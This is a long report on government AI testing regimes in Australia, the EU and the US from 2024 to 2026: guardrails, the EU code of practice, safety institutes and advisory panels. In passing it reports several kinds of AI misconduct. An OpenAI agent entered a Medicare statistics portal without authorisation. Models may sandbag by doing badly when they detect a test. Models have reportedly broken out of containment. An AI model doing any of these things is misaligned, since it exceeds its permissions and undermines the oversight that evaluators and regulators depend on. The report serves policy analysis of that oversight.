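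The guardrail on data is the most likely place to find the group's influence. It would have required organisations to consider Indigenous people's rights over their data and cultural material. This was Janke's field, and the department linked the group's mix of skills to Australia's chance to lead on such questions. But officials could have included this requirement without the group, since the government had its own commitments to Indigenous Australians.

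### The testing guardrail

The department's proposal made some of the decisions that a test standard needs and left the rest open.

| Question | Answer in the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|
| What to measure | Performance on "specific, objective and measurable" metrics, and dangerous or unexpected abilities in general-purpose models |
| Method | Depends on the system's uses and risks, but developers of general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing |
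| When | Before the system goes on the market, then continuously |
| Who tests | The organisation that develops or deploys the system |
| Pass mark | None |
| Who certifies | The developer, a third party or a government body, still to be decided |

Adversarial testing is much the same as red-teaming. Monitoring would mean collecting data on the system in use to catch side effects and "model drift", a change in performance after release. A company would also have to keep its test methods and results on file for the authorities. It would repeat the certification periodically, and whenever anyone retrained the system or changed it enough to affect compliance.

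The department gave facial recognition as an example. Suppose a supermarket chain wants cameras to pick out known shoplifters. The developer would have to measure accuracy separately for different social groups, and might find that the system wrongly flags one in a thousand shoppers from one group and five in a thousand from another. With 2,000 visits a day from each group, the chain would stop two innocent people a day from the first group and ten from the second. The developer would have met its duty to test for discrimination, but because the guardrail set no limit on the difference, it could decide that any error rate below 1% was acceptable and pass the system for both groups.

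If the government had allowed developers to certify themselves, a single company could have chosen the metric, run the test, set the pass mark and signed the certificate. The department had a practical reason to keep that option open, because it was not sure there were enough qualified assessors. It suggested that the short-term arrangement might differ from the long-term one.

There is also a good case for not setting a numerical pass mark. The same guardrail had to cover face-matching cameras, recruitment software and chatbots, and no single score would make sense for all three or stay useful for long. The department expected technical standards to supply methods, and pointed to international guidance on testing AI systems and measuring bias. But someone still has to set a pass mark for each use, and the proposal did not name anyone to do it. Europe's code for general-purpose models, which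 independent experts wrote soon afterwards, went into much more detail.

### From mandatory to voluntary to existing law

The government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard alongside the proposals so that organisations could adopt similar practices before any law passed. The department offered three ways to make the guardrails compulsory: amending existing laws sector by sector, passing a framework law that existing regulators would enforce, or writing a new AI Act. Consultation closed on 4 October 2024. The AIIA wanted the rules in place before the next election, to give businesses certainty and reassure a nervous public.

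After the election, Husic left the industry ministry on 12 May 2025, and Tim Ayres replaced him. Later that year the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing work on the guardrails and making new AI laws only as a "last resort". It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade, and feared that heavy regulation would hold this back. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead. By then, according to its *Artificial intelligence transparency statement*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had moved from the voluntary standard to the Guidance for AI Adoption, which has six practices.

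The Commission's figure is an estimate of what AI might add, not what the guardrails would cost. In 2024 the department had argued the opposite, that low public trust was slowing AI adoption and rules would help. The government could reasonably have changed its mind, since nobody had measured either effect. But Henry Fraser, of the Queensland University of Technology's law school, points out that the government's own consultation had found existing laws inadequate, yet the plan relied on them without acknowledging the contradiction.

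Fraser thinks the guardrails depended on Husic, who had driven the process, and that they "evaporated" when he left. The timing fits, but the Commission's advice gave his successor a separate reason to stop. The expert group had no official role by then, so it had no standing to ask the new minister for an explanation.

### The permanent body that never met

The government had intended from the start to replace the temporary group with a standing one. In the group's terms of reference, quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), it promised a permanent body to give officials "ongoing, multi-disciplinary, technical, and regulatory expertise on AI". The 2024 budget funded this body in a A$21.6 million package that also paid to reshape the National AI Centre, which helps businesses use AI.

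The department advertised for members and received 275 applications. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported what happened next, using documents released under a Senate order. By February 2025 officials had chosen 12 nominees, and Husic asked them for the paperwork for their appointments. They then heard nothing for six months. In August, within three months of Ayres taking over, his office told the department to inform the 12, but not the other applicants, that the body would not go ahead.

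The search for members of the panel that never met lasted 15 months and cost A$188,337, including background checks on candidates and independent advice on the fairness of the process. The government disclosed less checking than this for the panel that did meet.

Officials prepared answers in case nominees complained, citing the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" and saying that the government was considering how best to get expert advice. The pace of change is an odd reason to cancel a standing committee, which can keep revising its advice. It is a better reason to doubt that part-time advisers could keep up at all, which was closer to the government's eventual argument.

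The public learned of the decision in December 2025 from the department's answer to a question in the Senate. Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, complained that businesses had lost their voice on AI policy (Hawke, 2025, in *Labor silences business and panders to unions on AI*).

### In-house testers or outside advisers

By then, Ayres and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, had announced an AI Safety Institute. A spokesperson said the institute would test and monitor AI and identify gaps in the law "if and as they emerge", without relying "solely" on outside experts. Charlton said the government wanted every existing agency to take responsibility for AI, rather than a single agency in charge of it. He said the institute could still draw on specialists, unions, businesses and its counterparts overseas.

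Twelve part-time advisers meeting a few times a year could write a sensible duty to test, but they could not spend weeks trying to break a new model. Full-time staff with computers and secure access could do that, and they would learn which tests worked. Public service rules on conflicts of interest would also bind them, so they would be less exposed to industry than part-time advisers who may have other clients.

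However, the institute is less independent of the government, because it is a branch of the industry department, whose ministers also promote AI investment. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a set of internal briefings released later, gives the institute's budget as A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. One of the institute's four teams evaluates models, and the others track emerging risks, advise agencies and keep in touch with regulators. The institute has no statutory powers, so it cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

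Toby Walsh publicly defended the disbanded expert group's position. According to Evans (2026), in *AI Body Scrapped After 15 Months of Preparation and $188K Spent*, Walsh feared that Australia would repeat its mistakes with social media, "possibly on steroids", and miss its chance to prevent harm. He objected more to the delay in regulating than to the institute itself. An institute that finds gaps as they emerge can warn about a harm, but another part of government would still have to pass or enforce a law. Fraser thought the institute's budget was far too small for its tasks, and wanted it to have more independence and stronger powers.

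### The institute's first year

The department planned to be testing the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, itself by 30 April 2026. In May the institute agreed to share research and evaluation practices with Britain's AI Security Institute. In July a joint ministerial statement, published by the Attorney-General's Department, announced that the Australian institute had begun safety tests on frontier systems. The institute had also started research with CSIRO and finished a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks of many AI agents interacting. The Gradient Institute's chief executive, Bill Simpson-Young, had been a member of the expert group.

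The institute also contributed to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI testers. In an automated evaluation, software puts questions to a model and scores each answer, often using another language model to judge it, without a person checking each one, so testers can compare models on thousands of questions. The guidance is for outside evaluators working for governments and companies, whose methods the 2024 guardrail had not specified.

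Australia had taken part in the network's joint exercises before the institute existed. One, published in February 2025, examined whether models followed safety rules in different languages. Another, published that July, covered AI agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The testers in the second exercise mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, and treated the models' scores as secondary.

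### The duty to test returns

By July 2026 the government was changing direction again. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that a new Office of AI in his department would draft national standards, with legislation due in early 2027.

In September, OpenAI told the government that one of its agents had entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, without authorisation on 18 June. The agent took information that has since become public, and Albanese complained that the company had waited three months to report it. On 10 November he announced a law that would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A new regulator would work with the institute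 and could impose penalties, but Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the government had not yet set them.

The new plan is stricter than the 2024 guardrails about who does the testing, because it does not leave frontier companies to assess themselves. It also fills a gap in reporting. The guardrails would have required deployers to report serious failures to developers, but would not have required developers to report them to the government, so they might not have exposed the Medicare breach any sooner. But the November announcement covers only frontier companies. Only existing law would apply to the supermarket's cameras and the recruitment software, which the expert group's brief on high-risk settings was written to cover.

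## The independent experts who wrote Europe's AI testing code, 2024–26

Australia's officials proposed a duty to test AI but expected others to supply the methods. The European Union (EU) had already put such a duty into law, with a deadline, and asked 13 outside experts to supply the methods. Between October 2024 and July 2025 they wrote a code of practice that sets out, among other things, how developers should test their most capable models, and then they disbanded. The code passed to officials, to the companies that had signed it and, from June 2026, to a new panel of 60 scientists.

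### A legal duty without a method

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its chapter on general-purpose models puts extra duties on the developers of the most capable ones, which may pose "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. It presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

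Developers of such models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and the evaluation must include adversarial testing. Lawmakers named no protocol or tool in the Act, with good reason, since benchmarks go out of date quickly. European standards bodies were to write technical standards, but in the meantime developers needed to know what testing would count as adequate. The Act therefore called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, described the code as a bridge until the standards arrived.

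### Thirteen authors and a thousand commenters

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organised the work and chose the code's 13 authors from independent experts who had expressed interest. These five chairs and eight vice-chairs led four working groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert chaired the group on transparency and copyright, Matthias Samwald the group on assessing systemic risk, and Yoshua Bengio the group on technical ways to reduce it. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, also leads the *International AI Safety Report*. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on how companies should govern themselves. The nine authors from the last three groups wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on testing.

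The AI Office selected the code's authors for expertise, experience and independence, "including absence of financial interests", according to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). This appeared stricter than the FDA's system, which allows waivers. But the drafts give only the authors' names and roles, not what each had declared, so readers had to rely on the AI Office's check. The rule also covered only the authors. In June 2025 Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman about alleged conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting.

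Almost anyone with a stake could comment. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide to the process, records that nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024 and that more than 1,000 eventually took part. They included developers, companies that build products on other firms' models, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first and second drafts drew 354 and 336.

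Commenters had about two weeks to respond to the first draft, four weeks over Christmas for the second and 19 days for the third. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties it explained took effect.

Industry members of the American committee that designed tests for hormone-disrupting chemicals could block a consensus. Nobody outside the 13 experts who wrote the European code could block any of its text. But companies had a different kind of veto, because they could refuse to sign, and a demanding code that no major developer signed would have achieved little.

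### What developers must test

The final text is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Every signatory with a model in the top group must assess four risks:

1. help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
2. loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
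3. help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
4. harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, for example to privacy, public health or democratic processes, and assess any that meet the Act's definition.

For each risk, the developer works out how the harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The code lists acceptable methods without requiring any particular one. They include question sets, red-teaming and "human uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers might find abilities they did not think to look for.

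The evaluations have to meet three criteria that resemble those the FDA set for drug trials in 1970. Internal validity means the result is accurate in the test setting, which requires, for instance, large enough samples and test questions that were not in the model's training data. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means other researchers can get the same result. Like the FDA's criteria, these set no minimum sample size.

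### How hard to try

A test can miss a dangerous ability if the testers don't try hard enough to bring it out. Suppose a developer would treat a model as dangerous if it could correctly answer 60 out of 100 difficult questions about making a toxin. The public version answers 35 correctly, refuses 40 and gets 25 wrong, so it appears safe. The testers then undo the model's training to refuse, give it a search tool and let it check its own work, and its score rises to 72. A criminal who got past the refusals would have something close to this modified version.

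The code calls this work "model elicitation" and requires it to be "at least" state of the art. Testers must match both the skill of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario under study and the conditions in which customers will use it, including any tools it will have. They must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly when it detects a test.

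The second draft had set numerical targets for this effort. For the most serious risks, the target was 75% of the engineering hours a company spent drawing out a model's abilities in its largest project unrelated to safety, and for lesser risks it was 33%. Other targets were for 80% of the evaluations behind the most serious findings to be state of the art and for half to be independently reproduced. The experts dropped all such targets in the third draft and told readers not to expect them back.

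They may have been right to do so. A developer could log many hours of testing without learning much. A percentage of good tests is no better, because a developer could raise it by dropping weak tests or splitting a good one in two. However, an inspector can check a number much more easily than judge whether a developer's best effort was the best available.

The definition of "state of the art" also became looser. In the second draft it meant methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of what a model can do, and it explicitly excluded saturated benchmarks. In the final text it means the "forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which goes beyond best practice, defined as what the developers of these models accept as best. Because this definition changes with the field, the code does not depend on any one benchmark. But the text alone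 does not establish whether a particular test was good enough, and each company must exceed a standard that its rivals help set.

The code's rules on people and access are more concrete. Testing teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question, which the code suggests they could show with a doctorate or three years' relevant work, for example. They must have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its written reasoning and internal signals. They also need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can spot a software bug that lowers the score. The code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

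### The company's own pass mark

Unlike the Australian proposal, the code requires a pass mark, but each developer writes its own. The developer must divide each of the four risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain why a model below a given tier is acceptable and add a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must either add protections and assess the model again or hold the model back. Before releasing the model, it must send the AI Office a report justifying the decision.

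Two companies could test the same ability equally well and still set different limits on acceptable risk. The experts could hardly have set one limit for all companies, because AI has no equivalent of the temperature limit for reactor fuel. But a company under pressure to release a model has an interest in a lenient limit, and the only check on it is the AI Office, which may lack the staff or the will to object.

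Testing continues after release. Developers must give independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, and may not normally delay publication of the researchers' findings by more than 30 working days. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning of it, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. OpenAI took about three months to report the Medicare breach to Australia.

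### When an outsider must test

Developers and their critics argued most persistently over whether someone outside the company should have to test a model before release, and the rule on this changed in every version of the code.

| Version | Outside testing before release | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "sufficient independent expert testing", for example by the AI Office | None listed, though the authors asked when such testing would be unnecessary |
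| Second draft, December 2024 | Only for risks where the developer cannot show that the model adds nothing to the risk from models already on sale, or lacks the expertise to test | No qualified assessor found after a "good faith effort" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | For every systemic risk identified, from 2 November 2025 | Model derived from a safe one or "similarly safe"; no qualified assessor found |
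| Final text, July 2025 | For every systemic risk identified, in addition to the company's own tests | Model "similarly safe or safer"; no qualified evaluator found despite an early search |

The second draft had the weakest requirement for outside testing. A developer needed outside testers only if it could not make its own case. From the third draft on, outside testing was the default, and a developer had to qualify for an exception.

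To count as similarly safe, a model must pose no materially different danger and score no higher than an earlier reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not add to the risk. A company's new flagship will usually score higher, so the similarly safe exception mainly suits smaller or cheaper models. Its weakness is that the reference model need not have been tested by anyone outside the company. Any model on the market before the code's publication qualifies if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

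How often developers can use the exception for a failed search depends on how many qualified evaluators there are. The experts suggest a public call that stays open for 20 working days. If nobody suitable responds, the developer can go ahead without an outside evaluator, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If ten developers each released three flagship models a year, and each model needed outside tests for all four named risks, there would be 120 evaluations a year. If each took 20 working days, they would occupy about 11 teams full time, in four very different specialisms. The field was small in 2025, and companies had grounds to worry about supply. But 11 teams may be possible to find, and requiring companies to hire evaluators gives people a reason to become one.

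An outside evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The developer still chooses the evaluator, and the evaluator cannot stop a release. The developer only has to explain in its report whether and how the evaluator's findings affected the decision.

### Too weak and too strict

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and LobbyControl published an investigation of the drafting based on interviews and lobbying papers. According to Euronews, they concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. Civil society groups could often respond to others' comments only with emojis on an online platform, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Corporate Europe Observatory's own account,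 *Coded for Privileged Access*, called this "Potemkin participation".

These groups oppose the industry, but the Commission's guide to the process confirms that developers had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs in each drafting round, as well as a place in the general meetings. The first workshop took place in October 2024 and the fourth was due in March 2025. The Commission's reason was that developers were the code's "main addressees". It makes sense to ask the people who will run a test whether it can work, and the AI Office said it would keep the discussions transparent. Still, developers had more chances than others to explain why a rule would not work. With the third draft, the Commission announced that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models.

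Developers had the opposite complaint. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called for substantial revisions to make the code less prescriptive and bring it back within the scope of the Act. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that industry bodies still objected to "burdensome" outside assessments after the third draft. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

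The legal argument against the code was strongest on external testing. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* noted that the Act did not provide for external tests like those in the first draft. The experts could answer that the code was voluntary and that a company could meet its legal duty another way. That answer would be less reassuring if officials treated the code as the normal standard and viewed any other approach with suspicion.

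The experts replied to complaints in notes printed in the second and third drafts, which summarised the objections to each rule and explained what had changed. Developers feared that outside testing would turn into government approval before release. In the second draft the experts pointed out that the results were due only at release, and that a company could disagree with them if it recorded its disagreement. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added a grace period until November 2025 for finding assessors, which the final text dropped. It also confirmed that a company could reject an assessor who would not protect its trade secrets, and that the AI Office need not do the testing. As a concession to critics, the same draft extended outside testing to every identified risk.

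This panel left a clearer record than most of the earlier ones, which makes it possible to roughly check the claim of capture. Developers lost more than they won on outside testing but got their way on much of the paperwork. The drafters dropped the numerical targets and cut reviews of a company's safety framework from every six months to every twelve. After complaints about paperwork, the third draft removed a separate check on whether companies were following their frameworks, but the final text put one back into the yearly review.

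The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also had a mixed view of the third draft. It found the safeguards "considerably diluted from the first draft" and the range of risks narrower, but welcomed a change that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in three of the working groups, was more critical and thought the draft had moved away from transparency and fundamental rights. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act, told IAPP (*European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*) that developers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for not upholding the code.

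It is impossible to tell from the record which changes came from pressure and which from good arguments. The 75% target was poor regardless of who objected to it. The political climate had also changed. In April 2025 the Commission published a plan to make Europe a leader in AI, partly by cutting red tape, which put the code in a difficult position, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). Supporters of a strict code answered that it would help business. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* argued that insurers could cover AI risks once there was a standard for reasonable care, and that doubts about safety were among the main things holding European companies back from using AI.

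### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act, as the industry had argued during the drafting. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list of signatories either. The Act still binds both companies. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that developers that do not sign can choose another way to report how they comply.

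The number 21 makes support for the testing rules look broader than it is, because the Safety and Security chapter matters only to developers of the most advanced models. The experts assumed there would be five to 15 such developers.

### After the authors left

The experts published a list of requests along with the code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They wanted regular reviews, such as every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. They asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to change how it recruited, because Britain's AI Security Institute was hiring experts whom the EU also needed. They warned that the compute threshold might soon catch hundreds of models instead of the handful they had in mind. They also proposed a unit to watch the frontier of AI, since this work was "nobody's job" while the AI Office's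 staff were so busy with urgent deadlines.

None of this bound the Commission, and the authors no longer had a role from which to press for it. Updating the code also faces an obstacle that an ordinary regulation would not. Companies agree to a particular text, and according to the third draft, signatories would have to sign any update. A tougher version could therefore have fewer signatories than the original.

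The code has force because the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed it as an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, although following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. They have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. The taskforce gives companies a continuing say in what the code means after its independent authors have gone. The lead industry gained a similar position through Kehoe's laboratory, but a regulator chairs the taskforce.

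For the first year, the developers' duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers put pressure on companies to follow the voluntary code, because a company that ignores it needs another way to explain convincingly to the AI Office how it tested its model.

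### The Scientific Panel

The Act also provided for a standing committee, the Scientific Panel. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced its 60 members on 1 June 2026, almost eleven months after the code came out. Companies, civil society and academics advise on the Act more broadly through a separate Advisory Forum, which gives industry a formal role without seats on the panel.

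Panel members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, for 24-month terms that the European Commission can renew. The Commission allowed at most three members from any one country. Most work in universities, and others work in public bodies, independent research or civil society. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës is the vice-chair.

Four of the code's 13 authors are members of the AI Office's own panel: Bengio, Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. If a rule proves as unclear as the drug panels' "effective, but" rating, the AI Office can ask one of them what was intended. But people who wrote a rule may be slow to find fault with it.

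The Act requires panel members to be independent of any developer of AI systems or general-purpose models, to take instructions from no one, and to declare their interests publicly. The AI Office must manage any conflicts. Members' declarations and biographies are on the Commission's website, whereas the drafts of the code gave less information about the people who wrote them. Ties to organisations that test models are harder to judge. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Experts like him know more than almost anyone about how such tests go wrong, but the panel advises on evaluation methods, and its advice could affect demand for their organisations' work.

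The United Nations' scientific panel on AI only assesses evidence, but the European panel can prompt a regulator to act. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with its reasons, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or should be in the top group but is not. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to, so the panel has less leverage here than CASAC, the EPA's committee on air pollution. The panel can, however, act without being asked, which the American reactor safety committee can now do only with its commissioners' permission. It can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer, and the Commission may appoint panel members to evaluate models.

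The panel's first serious business was a response to incidents in which developers had lost control of models. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about the incidents with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The meeting also covered AI that improves itself and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies for every instance in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result.

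The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel first met in person on 23 November. In the morning, the AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and invited them to propose topics. In the afternoon, members planned their initial work on evaluations and on the code's four risks, with wider social risks alongside manipulation. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

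## The US government's AI testing centre and its advisers, 2023–26

The European Commission can now demand documents from an AI developer and fine one that breaks the rules. The United States has no comparable law, so its government has tested unreleased models only when their developers agreed. Since 2023 a small centre in the Commerce Department has done most of this testing, under three names. Its outside advisers had much less say than the experts who wrote the European code, and in 2026 control over testing shifted towards the White House and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and defends military networks.

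### Three groups of advisers

The National AI Advisory Committee had the strongest legal basis. FedScoop (2025) traces it to a law that President Trump signed in 2020. Its members were to advise the President. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, ran the committee's office and announced its first 27 members in *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*.

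The law gave the committee a broad remit, including the AI workforce, legal rights and international cooperation, and its output was just as broad. According to NAIAC (2024), the committee's own summary, the first annual report alone contained 14 objectives and 24 proposed actions. Testing was a small part of the committee's output. In October 2023 it published advice on creating institutions to support safer AI, and it later issued findings on AI safety and a recommendation on field testing, but none of these was a test standard with a method and a pass mark.

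According to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025), the committee's members voted on 28 January 2025 for a draft report to the new administration on ten priorities, with American competitiveness a prominent theme. The administration's main order on testing AI models came 16 months later and gave the committee no role. The President could not abolish the committee by order because Congress had created it, but he was not obliged to use it.

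In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to its AI Safety and Security Board, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, along with academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. That November the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, for AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water. The framework encouraged developers to test for dangerous capabilities and to support independent assessments of the riskiest models, but let developers choose the methods. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. Other agencies followed, and the government terminated 150 advisory committees at science agencies that year, according to a Union of Concerned Scientists count reported by Michigan Public.

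The third group, a consortium that NIST announced in 2023 and launched in 2024, still exists. More than 280 organisations joined, among them the companies whose models the government wanted to test. Members do technical work alongside NIST under a cooperative research agreement, so the consortium is closer to a shared laboratory than to an advisory panel. In May 2026 NIST removed "Safety Institute" from its name, called it the NIST AI Consortium, and gave it six task groups:

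- one writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for checking that an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use;
- one builds tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, for a NIST programme called ARIA;
- one looks for gaps in the science of evaluation;
- one works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models;
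- one designs templates for documenting data, models and tests;
- one, which NIST restarted from the old consortium, shares methods for measuring chemical and biological risks.

NIST admits technically capable organisations in the order they apply and does not try to balance industry against its critics. The zero drafts then go to private standards bodies, where companies again have a lot of influence. This is a sensible way to find out which tests are practical, but like the Australian guardrails, it does not settle who decides what counts as a pass.

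### One centre, three names

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST after President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation, and it expected to lose many of them. Elon Musk was then running the government's cost-cutting drive, which gave him influence over the institute's budget. His company xAI had signed an agreement to work with the institute, which was to evaluate xAI's product. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributes the institute's survival to pushback from Congress, support in the technology industry and the staff's technical skill.

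In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, according to CIO Dive, although the institute's standards had been voluntary. In September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

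The centre's work changed less than its name. Its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and assessments of foreign models. It also describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government, with the job of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, promoting nuclear power while judging its safety, but the centre has less power to abuse because it cannot refuse licences.

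It also has little money. Congress allocates it $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's 2026 funds at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year $10 million loan from a government technology fund. By its count, the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

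Between April and July 2026 the centre had two directors and an acting head. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

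### Testing by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the centre announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Later that month, without explanation, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the new agreements.

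These agreements gave the centre's testers early access to the models, which the drug panels of the 1960s did not have. But they did not oblige companies to act on the results, and the 2024 agreements did not provide for publishing them. These limits mattered in 2026, when the government intervened against particular models. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. According to Transformer, though, the outcome depended on a struggle among cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders, in which the centre's findings had little influence.

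Britain's institute has no power to regulate either, but its results are easier to find. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with these models list several vulnerabilities discovered by British testers and none discovered by the American centre. The centre may have reported some privately.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It covers one kind of danger, a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and gave officials 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary procedure for using it.

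| Decision | Who makes it | What the order makes public |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | The President | Ability to carry out advanced cyber operations |
| Method | The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting others | Nothing, since the benchmarks are classified |
| Who tests | Federal agencies, if the developer gives them access | No details |
| Threshold | The NSA's director, after consulting others | No number or definition |

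A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". For example, a developer whose new model is unusually good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as banks or power companies, who get the model early so that they can repair their systems before attackers have it. The developer would release the model to everyone only after that.

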